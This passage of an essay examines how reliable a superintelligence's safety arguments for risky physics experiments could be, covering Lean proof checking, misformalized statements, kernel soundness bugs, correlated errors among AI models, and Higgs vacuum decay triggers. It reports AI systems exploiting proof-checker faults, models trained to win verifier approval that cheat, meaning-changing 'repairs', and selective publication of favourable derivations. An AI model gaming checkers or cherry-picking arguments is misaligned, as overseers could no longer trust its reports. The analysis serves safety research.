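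The classification therefore survived a broken step that had stood for 40 years, whereas the theorem about Higgs fields did not survive its error. This may be partly because mathematicians had tested the classification in many ways, by searching for new simple groups and by using the list in other work. Those tests would probably have exposed a wrong entry or a missing group. A new safety argument for an experiment nobody has run would not have been tested in this way.

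Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one in every 440 pages. At that rate, a 30-page argument would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one, and a million-page argument would contain more than 2,000. The comparison is loose because a noteworthy problem need not be fatal and group theory is not physics. But it suggests how much a superintelligence would need machine checking if its safety arguments were very long. If the proof checker's kernel were reliable, length would matter much less.

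### One-third of the problem

For a shorter argument, the benefit depends on how much of the risk comes from calculation. When theory, model and calculation each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example, the chance of a flaw is about 3.0 × 10⁻³. If machine checking then reduces the chance of a calculation error to one in a billion, the chance of a flaw becomes

P(not-A) = 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × (1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻³

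Making the calculation a million times more reliable has cut the overall chance of a flaw by only a third. If a flaw of any kind has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to disaster, the error term falls from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths fall from 24,000 to 16,000. The real gain could be smaller, because calculation errors may be less likely than missing laws to hide a disaster.

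A proof checker helps more when an argument's mathematics is unreliable. If the chance of a calculation error starts at 1 in 100 instead, checking lowers the chance of a flaw from about 1.2% to 0.2%, a sixfold improvement. The remaining 0.2% comes from possible errors in the theory and the modelling, which checking cannot reduce. To bring the total down to one in a million, a superintelligence would have to reduce the chance of each kind of error to about one in two million.

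The checker also does not need to be close to perfect. If it let through a calculation error once in 100,000 arguments rather than once in a billion, the chance of a flaw would still be about 2.0 × 10⁻³. Further work on the checker would be wasted until theory and modelling had improved a great deal.

### Statements that do not mean what their authors intended

The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that the theorem the computer checked is the one people wanted to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that claim is false and can't be proved, but Lean still accepts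 it as a properly written statement.

An expert would notice this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 groups that fit no general family. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked those 26 definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the list would have been incomplete, and it should have been impossible to prove it complete.

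A safety theorem would lack this protection. Its conclusion is that something does not happen, and many mistakes make such a conclusion easier to prove. If the definition of a growing bubble is too narrow, a theorem that no bubble grows may be true while a bubble of another shape destroys everything. If two of the premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. A proof checker would accept the proof in either case, and a quick, simple proof might be a warning sign.

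Physics is especially prone to these mistakes. *AxQM* (2026), a collection of formal problems in quantum mechanics, notes that physics texts often use the same words for a physical object and the mathematical object that represents it. A careless formalization may turn a result into a definition. For example, someone could define the distance a falling object travels as half its acceleration times the square of the time, and then "prove" that formula from the definition. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though it contains no physics. An author can also put the hardest step of an argument among the premises, so that the formal proof never establishes it.

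Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often several AI systems made mistakes when translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Their own system, built on the language model GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all the valid translations the judges had rejected and confirmed mistakes for 23.8% of the 227 statements. The system could try again when Lean reported an error, and some of its repairs made the code valid by changing the statement's meaning.

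Newer models do much better. A judge rejected 54 of 454 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review found real mistakes in only four of those, less than 1% of all attempts, although the judge may have missed others. These were also textbook statements with standard definitions to draw on, while a safety theorem might need thousands of lines of new definitions. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance that a safety theorem did not mean what its authors intended would add about 10⁻³ to the chance of a flaw and cancel the gain from perfect calculation.

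A checked theorem can also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Xena discusses 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The proof may change too when it is translated into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement and asked for a Lean version. The written proof factorized x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot found the right factors and returned a valid Lean proof, which was therefore no evidence that the written proof was sound.

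Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. At one point the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the written version is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. In a safety argument, such a mismatch is harmless if people rely only on the checked conclusion, but it becomes dangerous if engineers design a machine around a number from an intermediate step in the written version.

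### Faults in the kernel and the computer

A fault in the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. The worst case is a proof of falsehood, an accepted proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

AI models have recently become very good at finding such faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number found in Lean's kernel and in the independent programs that recheck Lean proofs. In July of that year, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, passed two checkers. Lean's creator writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that its developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. Lean's release notes for that September (Lean, 2026) describe three kernel faults that developers found with AI and repaired. *Why is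 it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) points out that Isabelle and many other proof checkers have had such faults too. It argues that designers of systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, and that a smaller one would be easier to trust.

Faults like these are unlikely to spoil a proof written in good faith. Someone can trigger the ones de Moura describes only by bypassing Lean's normal input and sending unusual definitions directly to the kernel. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept is a greater concern, because it might find a fault more easily than a proof. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked. A superintelligence would be far better at finding such faults, and if it wanted permission to run an experiment, its supervisors could not assume that it would avoid using them.

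Breitner's answer was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude models wrote the program and the proof under his supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that con-leche's own proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not faults in the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, or in the supporting software that runs with it. The proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and trusting it means trusting Lean's official kernel, which checked it.

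The computer can also fail, for instance if a stray particle flips a bit in memory and changes the result of a step. Lean's strictest check includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Random faults rarely repeat, so running the same check on several machines should expose nearly all of them, but a design mistake in a processor would repeat on every machine of that type.

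These kernel faults add less to the total chance of error than their number suggests. After fixing a fault, people can rerun the proofs, and most will still pass. In the example with three kinds of error, a kernel would have to fail on about one argument in a thousand to add as much as theory errors or modelling errors alone.

### Assumptions that come into the open

Formalization checks calculations and can also reveal some model errors, because a formal proof fails if it depends on an unwritten assumption. *FormalScience* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing physics, lists several ways meaning can shift in translation. One useful shift is that premises a physicist left unstated appear as explicit conditions of the theorem.

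Earlier collider arguments had gaps of this kind. The argument from the Moon's survival needed the premise that a strangelet created there would be slow enough to stay intact. The argument from supernovae needed the premise that a strangelet would last until it became part of a star. In a formal proof, someone would have had to add each missing premise to reach the conclusion, and critics could then have attacked it directly. Dar and Kent found these gaps by thinking hard about the arguments, but a proof checker would have found them mechanically, unless the people formalizing the argument had built the premise into a definition without noticing.

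Software can make such assumptions easier to inspect. *PaperFormalizer* displays each condition of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the original paper, and marks conditions that the paper never states. An author can review the list without reading the proof. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) separates mathematical axioms (established results that the formalization assumes without proof) from physical postulates (claims about nature). A Lean command then prints every axiom and postulate that a result depends on. The paper argues that the typical mistake in AI-written physics is to present an invented or unphysical assumption as a derived result, so a complete list would be especially useful for checking an AI's work. People still have to read the definitions, because the command does not show whether a definition is misleading.

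Whether a proof checker catches a mistake can depend on how people write the model. A checker could have caught the mix-up of pounds and newtons that led to the loss of the Mars spacecraft in 1999 if the programs had treated forces in the two units as different kinds of object, but not if both had used plain numbers. *FormalScience* reports that translations into Lean often replace the special notation of physics with simpler mathematical objects, which can remove the information needed to catch such a mistake.

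Formalization is much weaker against a clearly stated but false premise. If the designers of Castle Bravo had the wrong equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, a proof checker would have accepted those equations and confirmed the wrong yield. It would also accept wrong laws of physics.

If formalization exposed half of all model errors and nearly all calculation errors, the chance of a flaw in the earlier example would fall from 3.0 × 10⁻³ to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Nobody has measured the real share. It is probably highest for gaps between one step and the next, and lowest for things the whole model leaves out.

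If an argument leaves something out, though, a formal proof has to state the assumption that the omission doesn't matter. The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere compared the heat from nitrogen fusion with the heat that escapes as X-rays. Proving from this comparison that the air cannot burn would have required the premise that no other reaction supplies a significant amount of heat. Formalization would have made that premise explicit, so physicists could look for exceptions, but they would still have needed experiments with nuclei to find out whether it was true.

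## What several independent derivations add

Machine checking makes one argument more reliable. A superintelligence could also produce several arguments for the same conclusion, and the experiment would be safe if even one of them were sound. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments would fail for separate reasons.

### How shared failures limit redundancy

Suppose two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and their failures are independent, so finding a flaw in one would not change the chance of a flaw in the other. The chance that both are wrong is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. Five such arguments would all be wrong with probability 10⁻¹⁵, which is Kent's limit for a year, and ten with probability 10⁻³⁰.

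Engineers distrust this calculation because several supposedly independent safeguards can fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

Suppose that 5% of each argument's failures have causes that would make every other argument fail too. These shared causes have a probability of 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and each argument has a further 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing by itself. The chance that all n arguments are wrong is then approximately

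5 × 10⁻⁵ + (9.5 × 10⁻⁴)ⁿ

| Number of arguments | All wrong, if failures are independent | All wrong, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding a second argument cuts the chance of error by a factor of about twenty, but a third cuts what remains by less than 2%. Adding arguments cannot reduce the chance that they all fail from a shared cause. That chance falls only if the arguments become more reliable or have fewer causes of failure in common. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, meeting Kent's limit requires that no more than one in a trillion of its failures come from a shared cause.

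Adding arguments may reduce the danger even less than it reduces the chance of error. In the earlier example with three kinds of flaw, missing laws led to disaster in 1 case in 100 and accounted for nearly all of an error term of about 10⁻⁶. If the shared failures are all missing laws, the error term for ten arguments is 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻², or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Using ten arguments then makes an error twenty times less likely but only halves the risk.

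Derivations may also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of questions are hard, and that each derivation goes wrong on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each is wrong 1 time in 1,000 overall, but two are both wrong 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Ten are all wrong 1 time in 10¹², so adding derivations still reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, but more slowly than if they were independent. That chance stops falling towards zero only if there are some questions that every reasoner gets wrong, however many try.

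Unrelated mistakes in two long calculations rarely produce the same wrong number, so agreement on a number is good evidence that both calculations are right. Agreement that an experiment is "safe" is weaker evidence, because there are only two possible verdicts and unrelated mistakes can easily produce the same one. Separate derivations therefore give more protection if reasoners also compare the quantities they calculate along the way, such as the size at which a bubble would start to grow.

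### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran every version on a million more.

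Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. A shared teacher was not the cause either, because every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities.

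They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Testing may also catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, checking makes each argument more reliable but increases the proportion of the remaining failures that are shared. A superintelligence could then not assume that this proportion would stay at, say, 5% as its arguments improved.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used students, short programs and a single task, and they did not conclude that redundancy was useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI systems in place of the students. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake concerned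 the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs into every possible trio and took each trio's majority vote. This reduced the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Most trios never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the individual faults but not a fault that some programs shared.

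### AI models that make the same mistakes

Current AI models give some idea of how often separately developed reasoners make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

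*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives several reasons why being made by different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, including overlapping public training data and shared base models and tests. Strong models also make mistakes mainly on hard questions, so some overlap in their mistakes may be unavoidable.

Researchers often measure shared error by correlation, which is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as Google's Gemini models had with one another.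 The correlation between a leading model and a weaker one with downloadable weights was only 0.07. A weaker reasoner may therefore be a useful check on a stronger one because it makes different mistakes, although it makes more of them.

But correlations between pairs do not determine the floor. Suppose that three arguments are each wrong half the time, and that any two of them fail independently. All three might still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never, and examining them only in pairs would not distinguish these cases.

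Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers and found that all of them got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on how often pairs of language models erred together predicted only about 2%. There was no gap for two language models, but it widened as Chen added more, which is what would happen if every model fails on some of the same problems.

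Seventeen problems are too few for a precise rate, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a problem that no model could solve. Newer models would also solve many of the 17. But Chen found that the form of the question made a large difference. When models could choose from a list of answers, at least one of them got each of 79 science questions right. Without the list, there were ten questions that no model got right. Searching for ways an experiment might be dangerous is like answering without the list, because nobody can supply a set of possibilities that is sure to include the right one.

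Majority voting can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A ruler should therefore not settle a dispute about safety by counting votes. If nine derivations show no danger and the tenth shows a danger, the experiment should wait until someone has explained the difference, even though most such alarms will be false.

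### A tested safeguard paired with one that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes justify multiplying two probabilities even when failures are not independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance of both failing would not necessarily be 1 in a million, because a situation that defeats one may also be hard for the other.

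But the backup may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning that its design will not fail in any situation. Let p be the chance that the main system fails when needed, and q the chance that the backup is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, that it fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both systems fail is then at most p × q.

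Multiplication is valid here because perfection is a property of the whole backup and does not vary between situations. A failure of the main system may show that the situation is hard, but if p and q are known, the failure is not evidence about whether the backup is perfect.

In practice people have to estimate p and q, and one misunderstanding of what the reactor needs could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for doubts that affect both systems:

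C + p × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which matches the recommended limit for claims about common-cause failure in British civil nuclear systems. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if we were certain that the backup met its requirements perfectly, the total would only halve, because the requirements might be wrong.

A superintelligence could apply this result to the equipment around an experiment, for example by pairing a control system it had tested millions of times with a simple physical limit on how many particles the machine can hold. The result is less useful for two theoretical arguments that the experiment is safe. Each argument is either sound on every run or unsound on every run, so repeated trials can't measure its failure rate. Doubts about the two arguments may also have the same source, in which case most of the uncertainty belongs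 in C.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof passed both Lean's official kernel and a recent version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in a different programming language.

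skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, quotes de Moura's explanation. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. nanoda did check that part, but had an unrelated fault elsewhere. The false proof put an invalid expression where the official kernel would not look, and gave it a form that nanoda would accept.

Nanoda's developers had fixed its fault a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report of nanoda's fault. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel. This is less surprising, because Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from that kernel and "not really an independent implementation".

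According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post, Kumar knew about the flaw and used it playfully to publicize his company, which relies on a different checker, so this was not an AI system cheating unprompted. The post adds that anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

Other faults show that a second checker is worth having. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe a flaw that OpenAI reported using its internal models. An OpenAI agent then built two false proofs from it, and nanoda rejected both. But the notes also describe another invalid proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. In late November, Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers, was testing 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97, but one of them got past six other checkers.

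### Searching for whatever passes

Checkers with independent flaws protect much better against accidental errors than against a deliberate search for an invalid proof they all accept. Suppose two checkers each accept one invalid proof in a million, for unrelated reasons. An honest mistake then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting past both. But a search through a trillion invalid proofs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that both accept.

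An intelligent searcher would need far fewer attempts. It might find a fault in one checker after a million attempts and a fault in the other after another million, then build a proof that exploits both. The attempts add up instead of multiplying, so ten checkers would take about ten million attempts rather than 10⁶⁰, provided that one proof could exploit all their faults. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that one proof can exploit faults in two checkers.

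A safety argument can go through the same kind of selection. Suppose a ruler generates 1,000 flawed arguments and its reviewers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the flaw in each. There is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and anyone who sees only that argument will think it has passed a strict test. Selection also makes agreement between derivations misleading. If twenty derivations give mixed results and the ruler publishes only the five that find no danger, their agreement is not evidence of safety.

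It is uncertain how readily AI systems will search in this way. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* presents a $256 bet about how well such a search would work, between Max, who has a background in computer security, and Thomas, who works on Lean. Max argues that companies will train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. He expects that within a year, an AI-written false proof will fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Thomas also expects some models to cheat, but he thinks experts should catch the exploits because they require unusual code and tend to break when people inspect them in several ways.

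A superintelligent ruler would have a reason not to fool itself, because getting a bad argument past its own reviewers would not make empty space more stable, and a disaster would normally defeat its aims along with everyone else's. But this protection fails if the ruler values the experiment more than survival. It may also fail if developers have trained the part of the system that proposes experiments to win approval regardless of what happens afterwards.

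A reasoner can search this way without intending to deceive. It might check an unwelcome result until it finds a mistake, but accept a welcome one after a single check. It would then gradually collect flawed arguments for the conclusion it prefers. To prevent this, a ruler could choose its derivations before knowing their conclusions, keep a record of every attempt, and reward its checkers for finding flaws.

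### One ruler with many reasoners

Copies of the ruler would be the easiest reasoners to produce, but they would share its training, concepts and data. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from different models.

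These correlations limit what averaging can achieve. If all the estimates are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging them cannot reduce the typical error below √r times its original size. An unlimited number of copies would reduce the error by only about 5%, and an unlimited number of different models by about 23%. In a test with larger models, Chen found correlations of 0.80 for samples from one model and 0.42 for different models. These values may not apply to a superintelligence, but its copies would still share whatever misconceptions it had acquired in training.

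Giving the copies different instructions would probably not be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. A superintelligence could go further and train new reasoners from scratch on different data. It might withhold the accepted theories from some of them and see what laws they inferred from the observations.

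Methods chosen to differ can in theory do better than independent ones, if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for another. The finding that accurate models share more mistakes suggests that this diversity becomes harder to achieve as reasoners improve. A ruler might have to include some reasoners less capable than itself.

Arguments from different physical principles, such as Giddings and Mangano's arguments from evaporation and from white dwarfs, may have less in common than different reasoners do. If the arguments were written as formal proofs, a superintelligence could list the premises of each and look for any that appear in more than one.

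Suppose two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and both depend on a premise with a 1-in-100,000 chance of being false. The chance that both are wrong is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the shared premise. Another argument could reduce this chance substantially only if it did not depend on that premise. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers already look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, instead of trusting that separate teams will happen to make different mistakes.

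However, a list of premises does not include assumptions that nobody has noticed. All the reasoners would also work from the same record of observations. They might interpret that evidence differently, but adding more reasoners would not supply an observation that nobody has made.

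## What better theory can settle about Higgs vacuum decay

Physicists can answer some questions about a doomsday experiment without new observations, by working out what known laws imply. The best-studied example is vacuum decay through the Higgs field. Theorists have calculated what would trigger it, but they have disagreed for years about calculations that use only accepted physics. A superintelligence could probably settle such disagreements. Other parts of the problem depend on measurements or on laws that nobody knows.

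### Why empty space may be metastable

The Standard Model is the accepted theory of every known particle and force except gravity. It gives the Higgs field a potential V, or energy per unit volume, that depends on the field's value h. At large values,

V(h) ≈ λ(h) × h⁴/4

where λ measures how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself. λ changes with h because other particles interact with the field too. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes λ down as h grows. If λ falls far enough below zero, empty space would have less energy with a very large Higgs field than with the present one.

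Current measurements suggest that this happens. Strumia puts the top of the barrier between the two states at a field value of about 10¹⁰ GeV, compared with the present value of about 250 GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and physicists use it for field values as well as energies.) *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (Sun and Bian, 2026) also reports that the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, together with the strength of the strong nuclear force, point to a metastable vacuum. Its predicted lifetime is far longer than the age of the universe. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that decay may come 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but the wait is still so long that the correction makes no practical difference.

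The conclusion is sensitive to the top quark's mass. If the top quark were slightly lighter, λ would fall more slowly, so the barrier would lie at much higher field values, or V might never become negative. According to a 2026 essay, *Destroying the universe*, the measurements disfavour a stable vacuum by as little as 0.7 standard deviations on some assumptions. Chance alone produces an error at least that large in a given direction about a quarter of the time. *Destroying the universe* still puts the probability that the true values imply metastability at about 90%. A firmer answer will probably require data from the upgraded LHC in the early 2030s, or a new collider that makes top quarks more cleanly. A superintelligence might extract a better value from existing data, but it could not deduce the mass from the Standard Model, which takes it as an input.

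The calculation also assumes that the Standard Model still holds at 10¹⁰ GeV, about a million times the highest energy any collider has tested (about 10⁴ GeV, at the LHC). An undiscovered particle with a mass between those energies could keep λ positive. Theorists can calculate how each candidate particle would affect λ, but not which candidates exist.

### Why two colliding particles cannot trigger decay

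Strumia's calculation starts with a small region of radius r in which the Higgs field has a large value h. The energy of the region is roughly

E ≈ 4πrh² × (1 + λr²h²)

The first term is the energy needed to change the field from h inside the region to its present value outside. The second is the potential energy inside the region, which is negative because λ is negative. The second term outweighs the first when hr is greater than 1/√|λ|, and the region then grows if h also lies beyond the top of the barrier.

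The same condition sets the minimum number of particles in a growing region. A Higgs boson confined to a radius r has an energy of about 1/r, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant equal 1. Dividing the first term by 1/r gives about 4π(hr)² bosons, so a growing region needs at least 4π/|λ| of them. Since |λ| is about 0.01, that is roughly 1,000. Strumia also simulated the field and found nearly the same threshold.

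The number of bosons needed doesn't depend on where the barrier lies, but their total energy does. Strumia's estimate of 500 joules assumes a barrier at 10¹⁰ GeV, and a barrier at 10¹² GeV would require 50,000 joules. Neither is much energy, so the difficulty is concentrating it. With the lower barrier, each boson carries about 10⁹ GeV, over 100,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC, and all of them have to meet in a region less than a billionth as wide as a proton.

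Two particles with the same total energy would almost never have this effect. In the critical region, the bosons move in step and form a single wave, like the light in a laser beam. Two colliding particles contain no such wave, so they would have to create about a thousand bosons at once, all in the right pattern. Each additional boson makes this less likely, and the overall probability is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴.

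Using more energetic particles does surprisingly little to make vacuum decay more likely. Strumia repeated an earlier calculation by Mikhail Voloshin for a bubble with a thin wall. With enough energy, such a bubble no longer has to tunnel through the barrier, but two particles are still very unlikely to turn their energy into an orderly bubble. The exponent that suppresses the process never falls below about 16% of its original value. A Higgs bubble would have a thick wall, and Strumia's approximate methods give almost no reduction in the exponent for such a bubble. He acknowledges that his simplified bubble shapes cannot capture the full problem.

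Collisions have an exponentially small probability of producing enough Higgs bosons to trigger vacuum decay, according to a calculation that corrected a simpler one without using any new physical law. The number of ways to produce N Higgs bosons grows roughly as N! (N multiplied by every smaller whole number), so some physicists argued that collisions would easily produce large numbers of them, an effect they called Higgsplosion. The basic formula predicts this when N is about 4π/λ, which is also the number that would trigger vacuum decay. But the formula is an approximation that stops working at about that point, while the later calculation covers this range.

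If Strumia's exponent is right, cosmic rays cannot have triggered decay even if the vacuum is metastable. He allows for far more collisions than the collider safety reports did, because cosmic rays may be concentrated near the objects that accelerate them. This could raise the number of collisions at the relevant energies by up to 60 orders of magnitude, but he still estimates a total below e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹. At a probability of 10⁻⁴³⁴ per collision, the expected number of disasters is below about 10⁻³⁶⁵.

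On these figures, the universe was practically certain to survive its cosmic rays whether or not the vacuum is metastable, so its survival doesn't show that the vacuum is stable.

### Machines that might do it

A machine that supplied the thousand bosons directly would avoid the improbable step. Strumia simulated a spherical wave of Higgs bosons converging on a point. A wave that was slightly too weak formed a bubble that dissolved, but with a slightly stronger wave the bubble grew without limit. Less energetic bosons would also work, but the machine would need more of them. The simulation needed about 2,600 at a hundredth of the energy per boson, and at 1,000 GeV each it would take about 10²¹.

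Nobody knows how to make such a wave. A Higgs boson with an energy of 10⁹ GeV travels less than 0.0005 millimetres before it decays, so a machine would have to create all the bosons extremely close to the target. Strumia suggests colliding muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron, with their antiparticles. *Destroying the universe* estimates that with existing methods, an accelerator for these muons would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Most of the collisions would also fail to produce a Higgs boson.

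The essay's author considers the shape of the wave a more serious obstacle. The trigger needs each boson to be part of a wave that covers the whole sphere, but an ordinary collision produces a boson that starts from one place and moves in one direction. Building the wave from many separate collisions would leave debris that would probably ruin it. The debris particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so raising the field in a region full of them takes more energy, which makes vacuum decay harder to trigger. Preparing the muons themselves in a precisely matched quantum state would avoid the debris, but the author calls this "completely fantastical".

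Strumia also describes a design that doesn't need a supply of Higgs bosons. Four or more beams of electrons, all spinning the same way relative to their motion, would cross at a point. Their combined charge would create Higgs particles and antiparticles in pairs, drive the antiparticles out and trap the particles in the middle. Each trapped particle would make others more likely to join it, as in a laser, until the field there was strong enough to start a bubble.

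In Strumia's simulation, a beam strength of 90 in his units did not trigger decay, but a strength of 100 did. The stronger beams would contain about 20 million electrons with a total energy of about 160 million joules, or 44 kilowatt-hours. Strumia chose favourable conditions and left out some effects, including electrons scattering off one another and the heat this would produce. Since the outcome depends on small numerical factors, he says only a full computation can show whether the design would work. *Destroying the universe* doesn't discuss this design, so its 10% estimate for the chance of building a suitable state may be too low.

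A superintelligence could do that computation without building anything. To show that a particular collider wouldn't trigger decay, it would have to calculate the effect of that collider's beams. It is much harder to show that no machine could ever trigger decay, because the argument has to cover designs nobody has thought of.

### The dispute over tiny black holes

A tiny black hole might be an easier trigger. The rate of vacuum decay is roughly proportional to e^(−B), where B is very large in empty space. A black hole gives off radiation that gets hotter as the hole shrinks, and heat can push a field over a barrier. In 2015 Burda, Gregory and Moss argued that a small enough hole would make the Higgs vacuum decay before the hole evaporated. Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, mention an earlier analysis in which holes of up to a billion times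 the Planck mass, or about 20 kilograms, could trigger the decay. If this is right and the vacuum is metastable, a single such hole in our past would probably have been fatal, and anyone who could make one could trigger the decay deliberately.

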